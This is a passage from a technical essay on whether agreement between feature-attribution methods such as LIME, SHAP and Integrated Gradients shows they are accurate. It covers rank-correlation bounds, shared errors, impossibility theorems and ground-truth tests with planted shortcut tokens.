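$$\tau(A,T) + \tau(B,T) = 1 + \tau(A,B) - 4p$$

For a given level of agreement, the average quality of the two methods depends entirely on $p$, which nobody can observe without knowing $T$.

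### How a worse method can agree better

Abnar and Zuidema chose between methods by their agreement with a reference. This works only if the method that agrees more with the reference is also more accurate, which a limit on the methods' average quality does not guarantee. An example with four tokens shows that the method with higher agreement need not be more accurate.

| Ranking | Order | Tau with the reference $R$ | Tau with the ideal $T$ |
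|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal $T$ | a, b, c, d | 0.33 | 1 |
| Reference $R$ | b, a, d, c | 1 | 0.33 |
| Method $A$ | b, d, a, c | 0.67 | 0 |
| Method $B$ | a, b, c, d | 0.33 | 1 |

Anyone who judges the methods by the reference will prefer $A$, although $B$ is perfect and $A$ is no better than a random order. This happens even though the reference puts four of the six pairs in the right order. Its only mistakes are swapping "a" with "b" and "c" with "d". Method $A$ makes both of these mistakes and one more, but the two shared mistakes count as agreement with the reference.

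How accurate must a reference be to rule this out? Each pair that $R$ gets wrong can give a point to the wrong method and take one from the right method. To be sure that $A$ is closer to the ideal than $B$, its lead must be larger than all such errors could produce:

$$\tau(A,R) - \tau(B,R) > 2\,\big(1 - \tau(R,T)\big)$$

On SST-2 with DistilBERT, LIME's tau with Integrated Gradients is 0.24 higher than attention rollout's, a large lead by the standards of this literature. But this lead guarantees that LIME is better only if Integrated Gradients has a tau above 0.88 with the ideal ranking. With DeepLIFT as the reference, rollout leads by 0.07, which guarantees that rollout is better only if DeepLIFT's tau with the ideal ranking is above 0.96. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have a tau of 0.05 with each other, so at most one of them can be that accurate, and we can't tell from these results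 which one, if either, is.

These requirements are for the worst case. A much weaker reference can still rank two methods correctly if its errors are unrelated to theirs.

### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ make independent errors. On a randomly chosen pair of tokens, knowing that $A$ is wrong then doesn't change the probability that $B$ is wrong. The share of pairs on which both are wrong, $p$, is the product of their error rates, and the exact equation simplifies to

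$$\tau(A,B) = \tau(A,T)\cdot\tau(B,T)$$

Agreement with a reference works as evaluation when the method's errors are independent of the reference's. If the reference is better than chance, the method with the higher tau with the reference also has the higher tau with the ideal. A poor reference shrinks the differences between methods but doesn't change their order. In the four-token example, $A$ has a tau of 0 with the ideal, so its tau with the reference would also be 0 if their errors were independent. The observed 0.67 comes entirely from shared mistakes.

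Psychologists have long had the same problem, because nobody can observe a trait such as honesty directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) required agreement between measures, but they counted it as evidence of validity (that the procedure measures the trait) only when the methods were very different. Agreement between very similar methods was evidence of reliability (that the procedure gives consistent results). They regarded independence between methods as a matter of degree, so most real comparisons fall somewhere between reliability and validity.

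One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, a different trait, but those honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Most of the 0.74 presumably came from the rating procedure. For instance, children may have given their friends high marks for everything.

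Campbell and Fiske therefore also asked for discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits should not agree too well. For attribution methods, a different model is the natural counterpart of a different trait. Suppose LIME's ranking for one classifier agreed with Integrated Gradients' ranking for another classifier on the same text as well as the two methods agreed on a single classifier. The agreement would then come from the text or the methods rather than from what the classifier did. Neely and colleagues compared methods only on the same trained model, so even their high BiLSTM figures don't rule this out.

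Statisticians have estimated accuracy from agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when the true answer is unavailable. Procedures of this kind start with estimates of the true answers, use them to estimate each observer's error rates, use those rates to improve the estimates of the answers, and repeat.

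Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a more direct route for classifiers that answer yes or no. Let $\pi_i$ be classifier $i$'s accuracy, averaged over the two classes. They proved that if errors are independent within each class, the covariance between the answers of two classifiers is

$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)(1 - b^2)$$

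where $b$ measures how unequal the two classes are in size. This is the same product as in the equation for tau, with questions in place of token pairs. Because $b$ is the same for every pair of classifiers, the covariances reveal which classifiers are more accurate. They don't reveal whether the classifiers are mostly right or mostly wrong, since reversing every answer leaves the covariances unchanged. Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most classifiers beat chance.

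Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions*, extended the idea to classifiers that rank cases instead of labelling them. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, combined agreement with logical constraints, such as mutually exclusive categories, and estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four real datasets. Inferring accuracy from agreement is therefore reasonable in principle, but it is harder to justify for attribution methods because their errors are unlikely to be independent.

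### Why attribution methods share errors

Many attribution methods use the same gradients. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes even LIME as an approximate gradient. If gradients are misleading over a whole region around a text, several methods will be wrong at the same time.

Shared baselines have a similar effect. In Neely and colleagues' experiment, if the model reacted oddly to the padding token, that would distort the scores of every method that used the token as a baseline. LIME and leave-one-out share a different weakness. Both remove words and record how the model's output changes, so a word whose absence makes the sentence ungrammatical may score high in both, even if it contributed little to the original prediction.

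Methods can also share a blind spot without sharing any computation. Suppose a classifier's score for "negative" is

$$f(x) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1 if the words "dull", "lifeless" and "long" are present, and 0 otherwise. Either "dull" or "lifeless" is enough to add a full point. In a review with all three words, removing "dull" or "lifeless" changes nothing, and the gradient for both is zero. Leave-one-out and gradients therefore both give scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, and both rank "long" first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

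Jain and Wallace's best argument uses leave-one-out and gradients as the standard for judging attention because the two methods agree with each other. Part of their agreement may come from redundant words that both methods miss. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since attention can still be worse than either method.

A calculation with three methods shows how much a shared computation can distort the result. If all errors are independent, three taus are enough to estimate each method's quality:

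$$\tau(A,T)^2 = \frac{\tau(A,B)\;\tau(A,C)}{\tau(B,C)}$$

The table applies this formula to DistilBERT on SST-2, treating the average taus as if they came from one typical text. It includes LIME and Integrated Gradients twice, with a different third method each time.

| Third method | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Third method's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

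With DeepLIFT as the third method, LIME appears to be closest to the ideal. With Grad-SHAP, Integrated Gradients appears to be far better than LIME. Neither method has changed, and the tau between them is 0.29 in both rows. Integrated Gradients appears better in the second case only because Grad-SHAP is closely related to it.

Parisi and colleagues analysed this situation, using the term "cartel" for a group of classifiers that share a target other than the truth. Agreement within a cartel depends on how closely each member matches that target. They had malicious groups in mind, but a shared formula has the same effect. Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients both estimate an average gradient along a path from a baseline, so they will agree if both estimate it well, whether or not that average reflects the tokens' importance.

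The independence assumption can be tested with four methods, because it implies that three products of taus are equal:

$$\tau_{12}\tau_{34} = \tau_{13}\tau_{24} = \tau_{14}\tau_{23}$$

For LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and attention rollout, in that order, the products on the same dataset are 0.038, 0.003 and 0.007. The largest is 12 times the smallest, although no two of these methods are closely related. Some of them probably share errors, but their quality could also rise and fall together from text to text, which would distort the averages in a similar way. In either case, the formula for independent errors doesn't fit. Newer techniques, such as the one in *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (2024), model the dependence between predictors, but six attribution methods provide only 15 pairwise correlations from which to estimate it.

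Researchers still treat agreement between closely related methods as confirmation. In *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and good mental health from optical recordings of blood oxygen in the front of the brain. They explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP. They called the two methods complementary and wrote that consistent conclusions improved confidence. Of the 22 recording channels, both methods gave the same one the highest average score.

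But the two methods differ mainly in their baselines. In this study, Grad-SHAP drew many baselines from the training data and added noise, while Integrated Gradients used the training average. The match shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular baseline, but in Campbell and Fiske's terms this is mostly evidence of reliability. Wang and colleagues also cite brain research that links the same region to both disorders. That research is better support because it doesn't come from the network's gradients.

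*XALIGN* has a milder form of the problem. It compares TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees), KernelSHAP and LIME. The first two both estimate Shapley values, and KernelSHAP's linear fit is similar to LIME's.

Choosing methods from different families reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For instance, *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that assign importance to variables with no statistical association to the target. Similarly, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or an architecture, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used 46 difficult science questions and found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident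 wrong answers, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens.

A good comparison would need two methods that estimate the same quantity by unrelated computations. Sarpong and Commey require the same quantity because disagreement between estimates of different quantities shows nothing. Campbell and Fiske add that the procedures must differ, since agreement between similar ones shows little. Among the methods that Neely and colleagues tested, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP come closest to meeting both requirements, because they estimate Shapley values in different ways, although they share a baseline. The tau between their rankings was 0.04 on SST-2 with DistilBERT. If their errors were independent, at least one of the methods would have a tau of no more than about 0.20 with the exact Shapley ranking. Without that assumption, the limit is 0.52.

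### Methods that agree and are both uninformative

Attribution methods can share errors even without careless approximation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail at a basic task even when computed exactly. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

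The task is to infer how the output responds when one feature changes slightly. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would raise or lower the predicted chance of approval. The applicant sees only the attribution scores and must decide between two hypotheses. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of deciding correctly when one or the other hypothesis is true. The theorem states that for any decision rule based on a complete and linear method,

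$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves equality, so no such rule can promise to do better than random guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

- The feature is continuous around its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete features with more than a few values.
- The baseline includes values outside the small interval in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour.
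- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that interval with straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The decision rule must work for every model in the set, so the model for which it works worst determines its sensitivity and specificity.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the output is 0 when the feature is at its baseline of 0, and 0.3 when the feature is at its current value of 1. Completeness then requires a score of 0.3, whether the output has climbed steadily and is still rising at the current value, or climbed to 0.5 earlier and is now falling. The general proof changes the function outside an interval around the current value, which can give the score any value without affecting the function's behaviour inside the interval.

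The models in this proof add up separate functions of the relevant features, and on such models all complete and linear methods give the same scores to those features. Integrated Gradients and SHAP would therefore rank them identically, with a tau of 1, but a user would still learn nothing about how the output responds to small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient answers this question correctly for small enough changes, but the other two methods would outvote it.

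Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem to explain why disagreement between methods isn't accidental. The original theorem isn't about disagreement, and its proof relies on models for which the methods agree perfectly.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that attribution scores can also mislead outside the worst case, including on the kinds of networks people actually train. For a simple family of curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they show that under a mild condition on the baseline, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random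 guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did on the image datasets.

None of these experiments used text, and the theorem applies to text only in part. A word is either present or absent, so removing it to see whether the prediction changes is not a small change in a continuous feature. The theorem covers the numbers in a word's embedding, but few readers of a heat map want to know what happens if one of those numbers increases slightly. If the ideal ranking orders tokens by their share of the total change from the baseline, a complete method at least divides up the right total. The theorem therefore undermines agreement between Integrated Gradients and SHAP as evidence about local responses, but doesn't settle whether that agreement is evidence about some other kind of importance.

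Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a broader criterion. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model might be computing to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. By this criterion, even the plain gradient is uninformative if the model is known only to be differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative if the function is known to have small slopes and little curvature, and SHAP becomes informative if the trees are known to be shallow. Agreement between two attribution methods doesn't establish either of these conditions.

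## Whether there is one correct ranking to agree with

The bounds on agreement depend on the assumption that every prediction has one correct ranking $T$. Jukić and colleagues hold that each trained model has one, while Neely and colleagues suspect that many rankings may be equally faithful. We can check this on a model small enough to write out in full, but not on DistilBERT.

### Three tokens and two correct rankings

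Suppose a model's output is

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The text contains all three tokens, so the output is 1.3.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Deleting either token 1 or token 2 changes nothing while the other is present, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. Shapley values average each token's contribution over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. Whichever of tokens 1 and 2 is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. Token 3 always adds 0.3, so it ranks first under leave-one-out and last under Shapley values.

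Both calculations are correct. They use the same output and the same treatment of absent tokens, and neither involves sampling. But the scores measure different quantities. A leave-one-out score is how much the output would fall if only that token were deleted, while a Shapley value is the token's share of the whole 1.3. Using leave-one-out scores to divide up the output would leave 1.0 of it unassigned. Someone who used Shapley values to choose a single token to delete would pick token 1 or 2, and deleting it would not change the output.

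The words "dull" and "lifeless" were redundant in the same way, and their zero scores from leave-one-out and gradients looked like a blind spot shared by both methods. Zeros like these are a blind spot if a moderator wants to know which words made a filter remove a post, but they are correct if the post's author wants to know which single word to change.

So Neely and colleagues' suspicion is correct for this model and may be correct for "The plot drags badly" too. But some rankings are still wrong. Three tokens can be ordered in 13 ways if ties count, and the two methods produce only two of these orders. The model treats tokens 1 and 2 alike, so ranking token 1 above token 2 would be wrong for any question that also treats them alike.

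### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han and colleagues offer a general account of such cases. They treat an explanation as a linear model $g(x) = w \cdot x$, whose weights are the attribution scores, and ask how well it imitates the network $f$ near the input $x_0$. A method is then a choice of neighbourhood $Z$ and loss $\ell$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

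Here $\xi$ is random noise that alters the input. The loss is either the squared difference between two outputs or the squared difference between two gradients, which they call gradient matching. Eight methods fit this description:

| Method | Altered inputs used for the fit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small random noise | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus random noise | Gradient matching |
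| C-LIME (LIME for continuous features) | Input plus random noise | Squared error |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Input-times-gradient | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Random subsets of features, with more weight near the full input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random subsets of features, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
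| Occlusion (leave-one-out with features set to zero) | Input with one feature removed | Squared error in the change of output |

The three-token example shows how a different neighbourhood changes the scores. The sum of the deleted tokens' scores can serve as a prediction of how far the output will fall. Leave-one-out scores predict the fall correctly whenever only one token is deleted, but when tokens 1 and 2 are deleted together, they predict a fall of 0 and the output falls by 1. Shapley scores predict the fall correctly for that joint deletion, but their prediction is 0.5 too high when either token is deleted alone.

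No set of scores can bring all three forecast errors below 1/3. For scores $w_1$ and $w_2$, the errors are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $1 - w_1 - w_2$, which add up to 1.

Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem extends this argument to any model. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of allowed explanations, here linear models, and let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

be the worst loss of the best one, taken over all inputs. In the example $d$ is 1/9, the square of 1/3. The theorem states that however small an explanation's loss is in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least $d$. The proof is short. Every explanation in $\mathcal{G}$ has a loss of at least $d$ at some input, so it is enough to draw a neighbourhood that reaches from $x_0$ to that input. The loss must be zero only when $f$ and $g$ match throughout the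 neighbourhood (gradient matching allows them to differ by a constant). Otherwise the theorem makes no assumption about the kind of model or whether the inputs are continuous.

If the network is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem rules nothing out, because one explanation can be right everywhere. The eight methods still don't all give the same scores. The methods that add noise to the input return the model's weights, and the others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This is why the plain gradient and input-times-gradient disagreed about logistic regression in the study by Krishna and colleagues. The difference disappears for tokens coded as present or absent, because every token in the text has the value 1.

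The theorem leaves open the possibility that a single correct ranking exists. The neighbourhood in which an explanation fails may consist of strings of words that no reader cares about. The theorem is also about scores, while a ranking keeps only their order. If token 3 added 1.2 to the output instead of 0.3, the model would be just as far from linear, but leave-one-out and Shapley values would both rank token 3 first and leave the other two tied. Nonlinearity makes it possible for two correct rankings to differ, but whether they do depends on the model and the text.

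Han and colleagues also illustrated the theorem on a network with three hidden layers that predicted life expectancy from national statistics. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and recorded how much the output changed. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient were best at identifying unimportant features. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best. Each group did well on roughly the kind of change over which its methods fit their linear models.

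DeepLIFT remains outside the framework because its scores don't depend only on the function the network computes. (Sarpong and Commey are more lenient, and treat DeepLIFT's independence from the implementation as conditional on the network and the propagation rule.) Different neighbourhoods can therefore help explain a low tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients, but not between DeepLIFT and either of them.

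A defender of DeepLIFT might say that this is not a defect. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the process that leads to a prediction, and two networks can reach the same output by different processes. The correct ranking might then differ between them, and none of the eight methods could reflect that difference when their results depend only on the function. But the defender would still have to say which aspect of the process the DeepLIFT scores measure. The scores add up to the change in output, but this doesn't settle the question because many other ways of dividing that change do the same.

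### Baselines, interactions, dependence and error

Later work tries to trace particular disagreements to their causes, the simplest of which is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the point where both features are 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. Changing only the baseline, to (1, 0), changes the attributions to 0 and 1, because only the second feature then differs from the baseline.

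Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, hold baselines responsible for most disagreement. They trained a network on invented data in which the outcome was

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

and $X_2$ had a mean of 2. Measured from zero, $X_2$ contributes 2 on average. Measured from its own mean, it contributes nothing on average. A feature can therefore have one of the largest scores in an explanation and almost none in another, though both describe its effect accurately. Plain gradients differ more radically, since they measure how sensitive the output is to $X_2$ and give it a score of about 1 whatever its value.

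Koenen and Wright ran simulations with 12 features whose true effects they set in advance, training 200 networks in each setting. For each feature, they correlated each method's scores with the true effects over 1,000 test cases. With standardised inputs, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the SHAP variants all correlated strongly with the true effects. They conclude that this contradicts the disagreement problem.

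Koenen and Wright's conclusion goes too far for rankings. Their correlation coefficient compares one feature's scores across many cases. Adding a constant to all of that feature's scores, or doubling them, leaves the coefficient unchanged but can move the feature up or down the ranking within a case. Two methods could therefore correlate perfectly by this measure and still rank the features differently in every case, and Neely and colleagues compared rankings within cases. Koenen and Wright do acknowledge that shifts and rescalings bring the disagreement back once the scores are converted to ranks.

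The simulations also excluded interactions and correlated features. In the three-token example, leave-one-out and Shapley values both use a baseline of zero and still produce opposite rankings, so different baselines can't be the only cause of disagreement.

*GRANITE*, which Wright also co-wrote, adds the two causes that the simulations left out. To describe how methods handle interactions, it distinguishes three effects of a feature. The *pure* effect is the change in output when the feature is added with no others present. The *full* effect is the change when it is added last, which is the leave-one-out score. The *partial* effect is the Shapley value. In the three-token example, the pure effects are 1, 1 and 0.3.

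If two methods treat absent features in the same way, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it. The example has only one interaction, between tokens 1 and 2. Together they produce 1, while their separate effects add up to 2, so the interaction is −1. The pure effect of token 1 ignores the interaction and is 1. The Shapley value includes half of it and is 0.5, and the leave-one-out score includes all of it and is 0. Token 3 interacts with nothing, so every method gives it 0.3.

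The remaining cause in *GRANITE* is dependence between features. When a feature is absent, a method can average the output over all values of that feature in the data (*marginal* masking) or only over values that tend to occur with the features still present (*conditional* masking). In a model that includes the terms $X_3 + 2X_4$, with data where $X_4$ is scattered around $X_3$, the marginal effect of $X_3$ by itself is $x_3$. Its conditional effect is $3x_3$, because knowing $X_3$ also gives an estimate of $X_4$. Without the $X_3$ term, the model would no longer use $X_3$, but the conditional effect of $X_3$ would still be $2x_3$.

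Words in a text often predict one another. In a text about the Golden Gate Bridge, "San" is almost always followed by "Francisco". A method that replaces "Francisco" with whatever usually follows "San" will hardly change the text, so it will give the word a low score, which reflects how little the word adds to what the rest of the text already implies. A method that replaces it with a random word may give it a high score, which reflects how much the model's output depends on the word itself.

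*GRANITE* reduces disagreement by dividing the data into regions where interactions or dependence are weak. Among texts that contain token 2, the output is $1 + 0.3x_3$, so token 1 contributes nothing by any method and token 3 contributes 0.3. For a boosted-tree model of hourly bicycle rentals, dividing the data into at most eight regions left 4% of the original disagreement between the pure and full effects on individual predictions. The methods agree within such a region because the question is narrower, so their agreement is not evidence that either original ranking was right for the whole dataset.

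Finally, a method can compute its intended quantity inaccurately. *GRANITE*'s definition of disagreement excludes this error, since it covers only differences in how explanations handle absence or interactions. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, show how large the error can be. They explained the same predictions of BiLSTM news classifiers ten times with the same method. The average distance between KernelSHAP's scores in two runs was over six million with 100 samples and 1.7 with 150. Their software's defaults, 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME, were too low for many of their models.

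### When a disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey turn these observations into a principle. On their view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function (the rule for the output when some features are absent), a baseline, a path from the baseline to the input, and a distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise it reflects the choices behind the methods. They recommend a protocol of four steps for investigating a disagreement:

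1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the raw score for one label, and that they score units of the same size, such as whole words.
2. Compare the baselines and the value functions, including the choice between marginal and conditional masking.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a more expensive run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on the first three points.

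The protocol is sensible, but comparisons of attribution methods often skip it. In Neely and colleagues' experiment, for example, LIME and Integrated Gradients treated absent words differently. The low agreement between unrelated methods on DistilBERT may result from all the causes described so far, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The principle seems too strong. Two methods that share everything on Sarpong and Commey's list usually compute the same quantity, so any difference between them is an error and has little to do with the model. Some disagreements between methods that make different choices, however, are very informative. In the three-token example, leave-one-out gives token 1 a score of 0, while its Shapley value is 0.5. By the theorem in *GRANITE*, that gap can only come from an interaction, which here is that token 2 can replace token 1. Someone who saw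 only one of the two explanations would miss this. But the inference works only because both scores are exact and the methods differ in one known respect. Nobody can draw it from a tau of 0.11 between two approximations that differ in several respects.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The work discussed so far compares several methods on one trained model. Other studies apply one method to several models and find that the models' explanations differ. Papers sometimes cite both kinds of disagreement as evidence that explanations are unreliable, but disagreement between models is compatible with Jukić and colleagues' premise that each model has one ranking.

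Müller and colleagues make the comparisons separately. They trained 20 news classifiers with the same architecture on the same texts in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. The classifiers averaged 91% accuracy and gave nearly identical outputs. Across this dataset and three tabular datasets, the explanations from a single method still varied widely between models in most cases. The training data evidently allowed several solutions, and the networks had learned different ones.

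Thackshanaramana compared 93,510 pairs of SHAP rankings from models that predicted the same label for the same case. Spearman's coefficient was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs. The coefficient averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In data on criminal defendants, for people whom both models classified as high-risk, the boosted-tree program XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression to age.

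Part of the gap between types of model may come from the attribution method. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. According to Sarpong and Commey, TreeSHAP can treat absent features in two ways, and only one of them matches KernelSHAP's default. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both types of model on five datasets, the gap in average agreement was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation. That is possible, but removing the mismatch between the two SHAP algorithms could have had the same effect.

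A controlled experiment in the same paper gave a correlation of exactly 1 between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds. XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the models were probably identical, which makes this result weaker evidence than it looks. Neural networks correlated with each other at only 0.55.

Even a large real gap would be consistent with each model having one correct ranking, because two models that output the same label can be very different functions of the input. If one relies on prior convictions and the other on age, their correct rankings differ.

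A recent theorem also concerns differences between models, although its title suggests something broader. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can have three properties at once:

- *Faithful*: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution score for it is higher.
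- *Stable*: the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure could produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely related. A model can largely use either in place of the other, so one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another a model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income above the ratio. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The central theorem assumes only that both kinds of model exist.

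They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. This gives up completeness to keep stability.

The theorem's definition of "faithful" takes one set of attribution scores for each model as given. The theorem therefore assumes that every model has a correct ranking and shows that no single complete ranking can be faithful to all the models. This doesn't support the view that one model has many faithful rankings. The scores are also averages over a whole dataset, not scores for the tokens of one text. Neely and colleagues compared attribution methods within each trained network, so retraining can't explain why the methods disagreed on DistilBERT.

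### One ranking for each question

People who believe in a single correct ranking can reasonably reply to the three-token example that "which token mattered most?" has several answers because the question is incomplete. More specific questions have one answer each, such as "By how much would the output fall without this token alone?" or "What is this token's Shapley value, for this output and with absent tokens set to zero?" Han and colleagues similarly hold that once someone specifies the neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one that fits the model best there.

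Jukić and colleagues' premise then only needs to specify the question as well as the decision. For a given decision and question, a trained model has one importance ranking, apart from ties. If two methods are meant to answer the same question but rank the tokens differently, at least one ranking is wrong.

An ideal ranking defined by Shapley values can be computed exactly for short texts. A sentence of 12 tokens has 4,096 subsets, and running a classifier on all of them gives the exact Shapley values. The tau between a method's ranking and the exact one then measures how accurately the method estimates the Shapley order. It would not show that Shapley values are what a particular reader wants to know, which depends on what the reader plans to do with the explanation.

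Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both aim at Shapley values, yet they hardly agreed on DistilBERT. Even if many rankings are equally faithful, the two methods can't both have estimated Shapley values accurately there. The failure seems to depend on the network, since the two methods gave almost the same scores in Koenen and Wright's small network, which was trained on data without interactions. Deep-SHAP is a plausible source of the error, because Sarpong and Commey describe it as only a heuristic for more complex architectures.

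Even if Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP had agreed, that would not have shown that they approximated the Shapley values well. Suppose a single ReLU unit outputs $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with inputs of 2 and 1 and a baseline of zero. Deep-SHAP with DeepLIFT's basic slope rule gives the inputs scores of 2 and −1, and so does Grad-SHAP with that one baseline. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. This example also contradicts Sarpong and Commey's statement that Deep-SHAP is exact for networks made of linear layers and ReLUs. More samples would not bring Grad-SHAP closer, because it converges to an average of Integrated Gradients, which can differ from the Shapley values when features interact.

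One defense of Grad-SHAP is that it estimates this average correctly. That changes the question, which is legitimate if the user is told, but the claim can be tested. With padding as the only baseline, Grad-SHAP should match Integrated Gradients, yet their rankings differed on DistilBERT. The difference must come from the numerical approximation or from noise that the software adds. The more computationally intensive runs that Sarpong and Commey recommend would show how much of the difference disappears with more samples.

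Specifying the question also clarifies the original dispute about attention. If readers take a highlighted word to be one that the model needed, leave-one-out gives the correct answer by definition, at least once it is clear what deleting a word means. A low tau between attention and leave-one-out then shows that the attention heat map misleads those readers. Attention might still be a good answer to some other question about the model, but its defenders would have to state that question before anyone could test it.

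## What happens where the important tokens are known

Neely and colleagues accept rank correlation as a measure of quality when a ground-truth ranking is available. They cite *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (Yalcin, Fan and Liu, 2021) as an example.

Yalcin and colleagues first compared LIME and SHAP on a real dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. The methods named different top features for 1,527 of the 3,916 poisonous ones, and the data could not show which method was right. They therefore generated strings of 0s and 1s from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling strings from short blocks. A string counted as positive if one rule had supplied more than a set number of blocks. With a threshold of two, 11000000 is positive because it contains the block 00 three times, and the correct explanation is the six symbols in those blocks.

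They trained random forests (classifiers that average many decision trees) on such strings and measured what share of each method's top symbols belonged to the correct explanation. SHAP scored higher than LIME throughout, by 26% to 49% on average in three experiments.

This ground truth is a set of symbols, and the six zeros have no correct order, so there is no complete ranking to correlate with. It also describes the rule that produced the labels, which the forest may not have learned. Both methods, and the forests themselves, scored worse on more complicated grammars. Scoring explanations only for correct predictions, as Yalcin and colleagues did, helps a little, but a forest can predict the right label without having learned the rule.

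### Planting a token that decides the label

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added a check on what the model had learned. They worked with *shortcuts*, rules that predict the label in the training data but that nobody would want a model to rely on. For example, BERT models trained on film reviews learn to look for phrases like "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. The protocol has six steps:

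1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a new token that always goes with one label.
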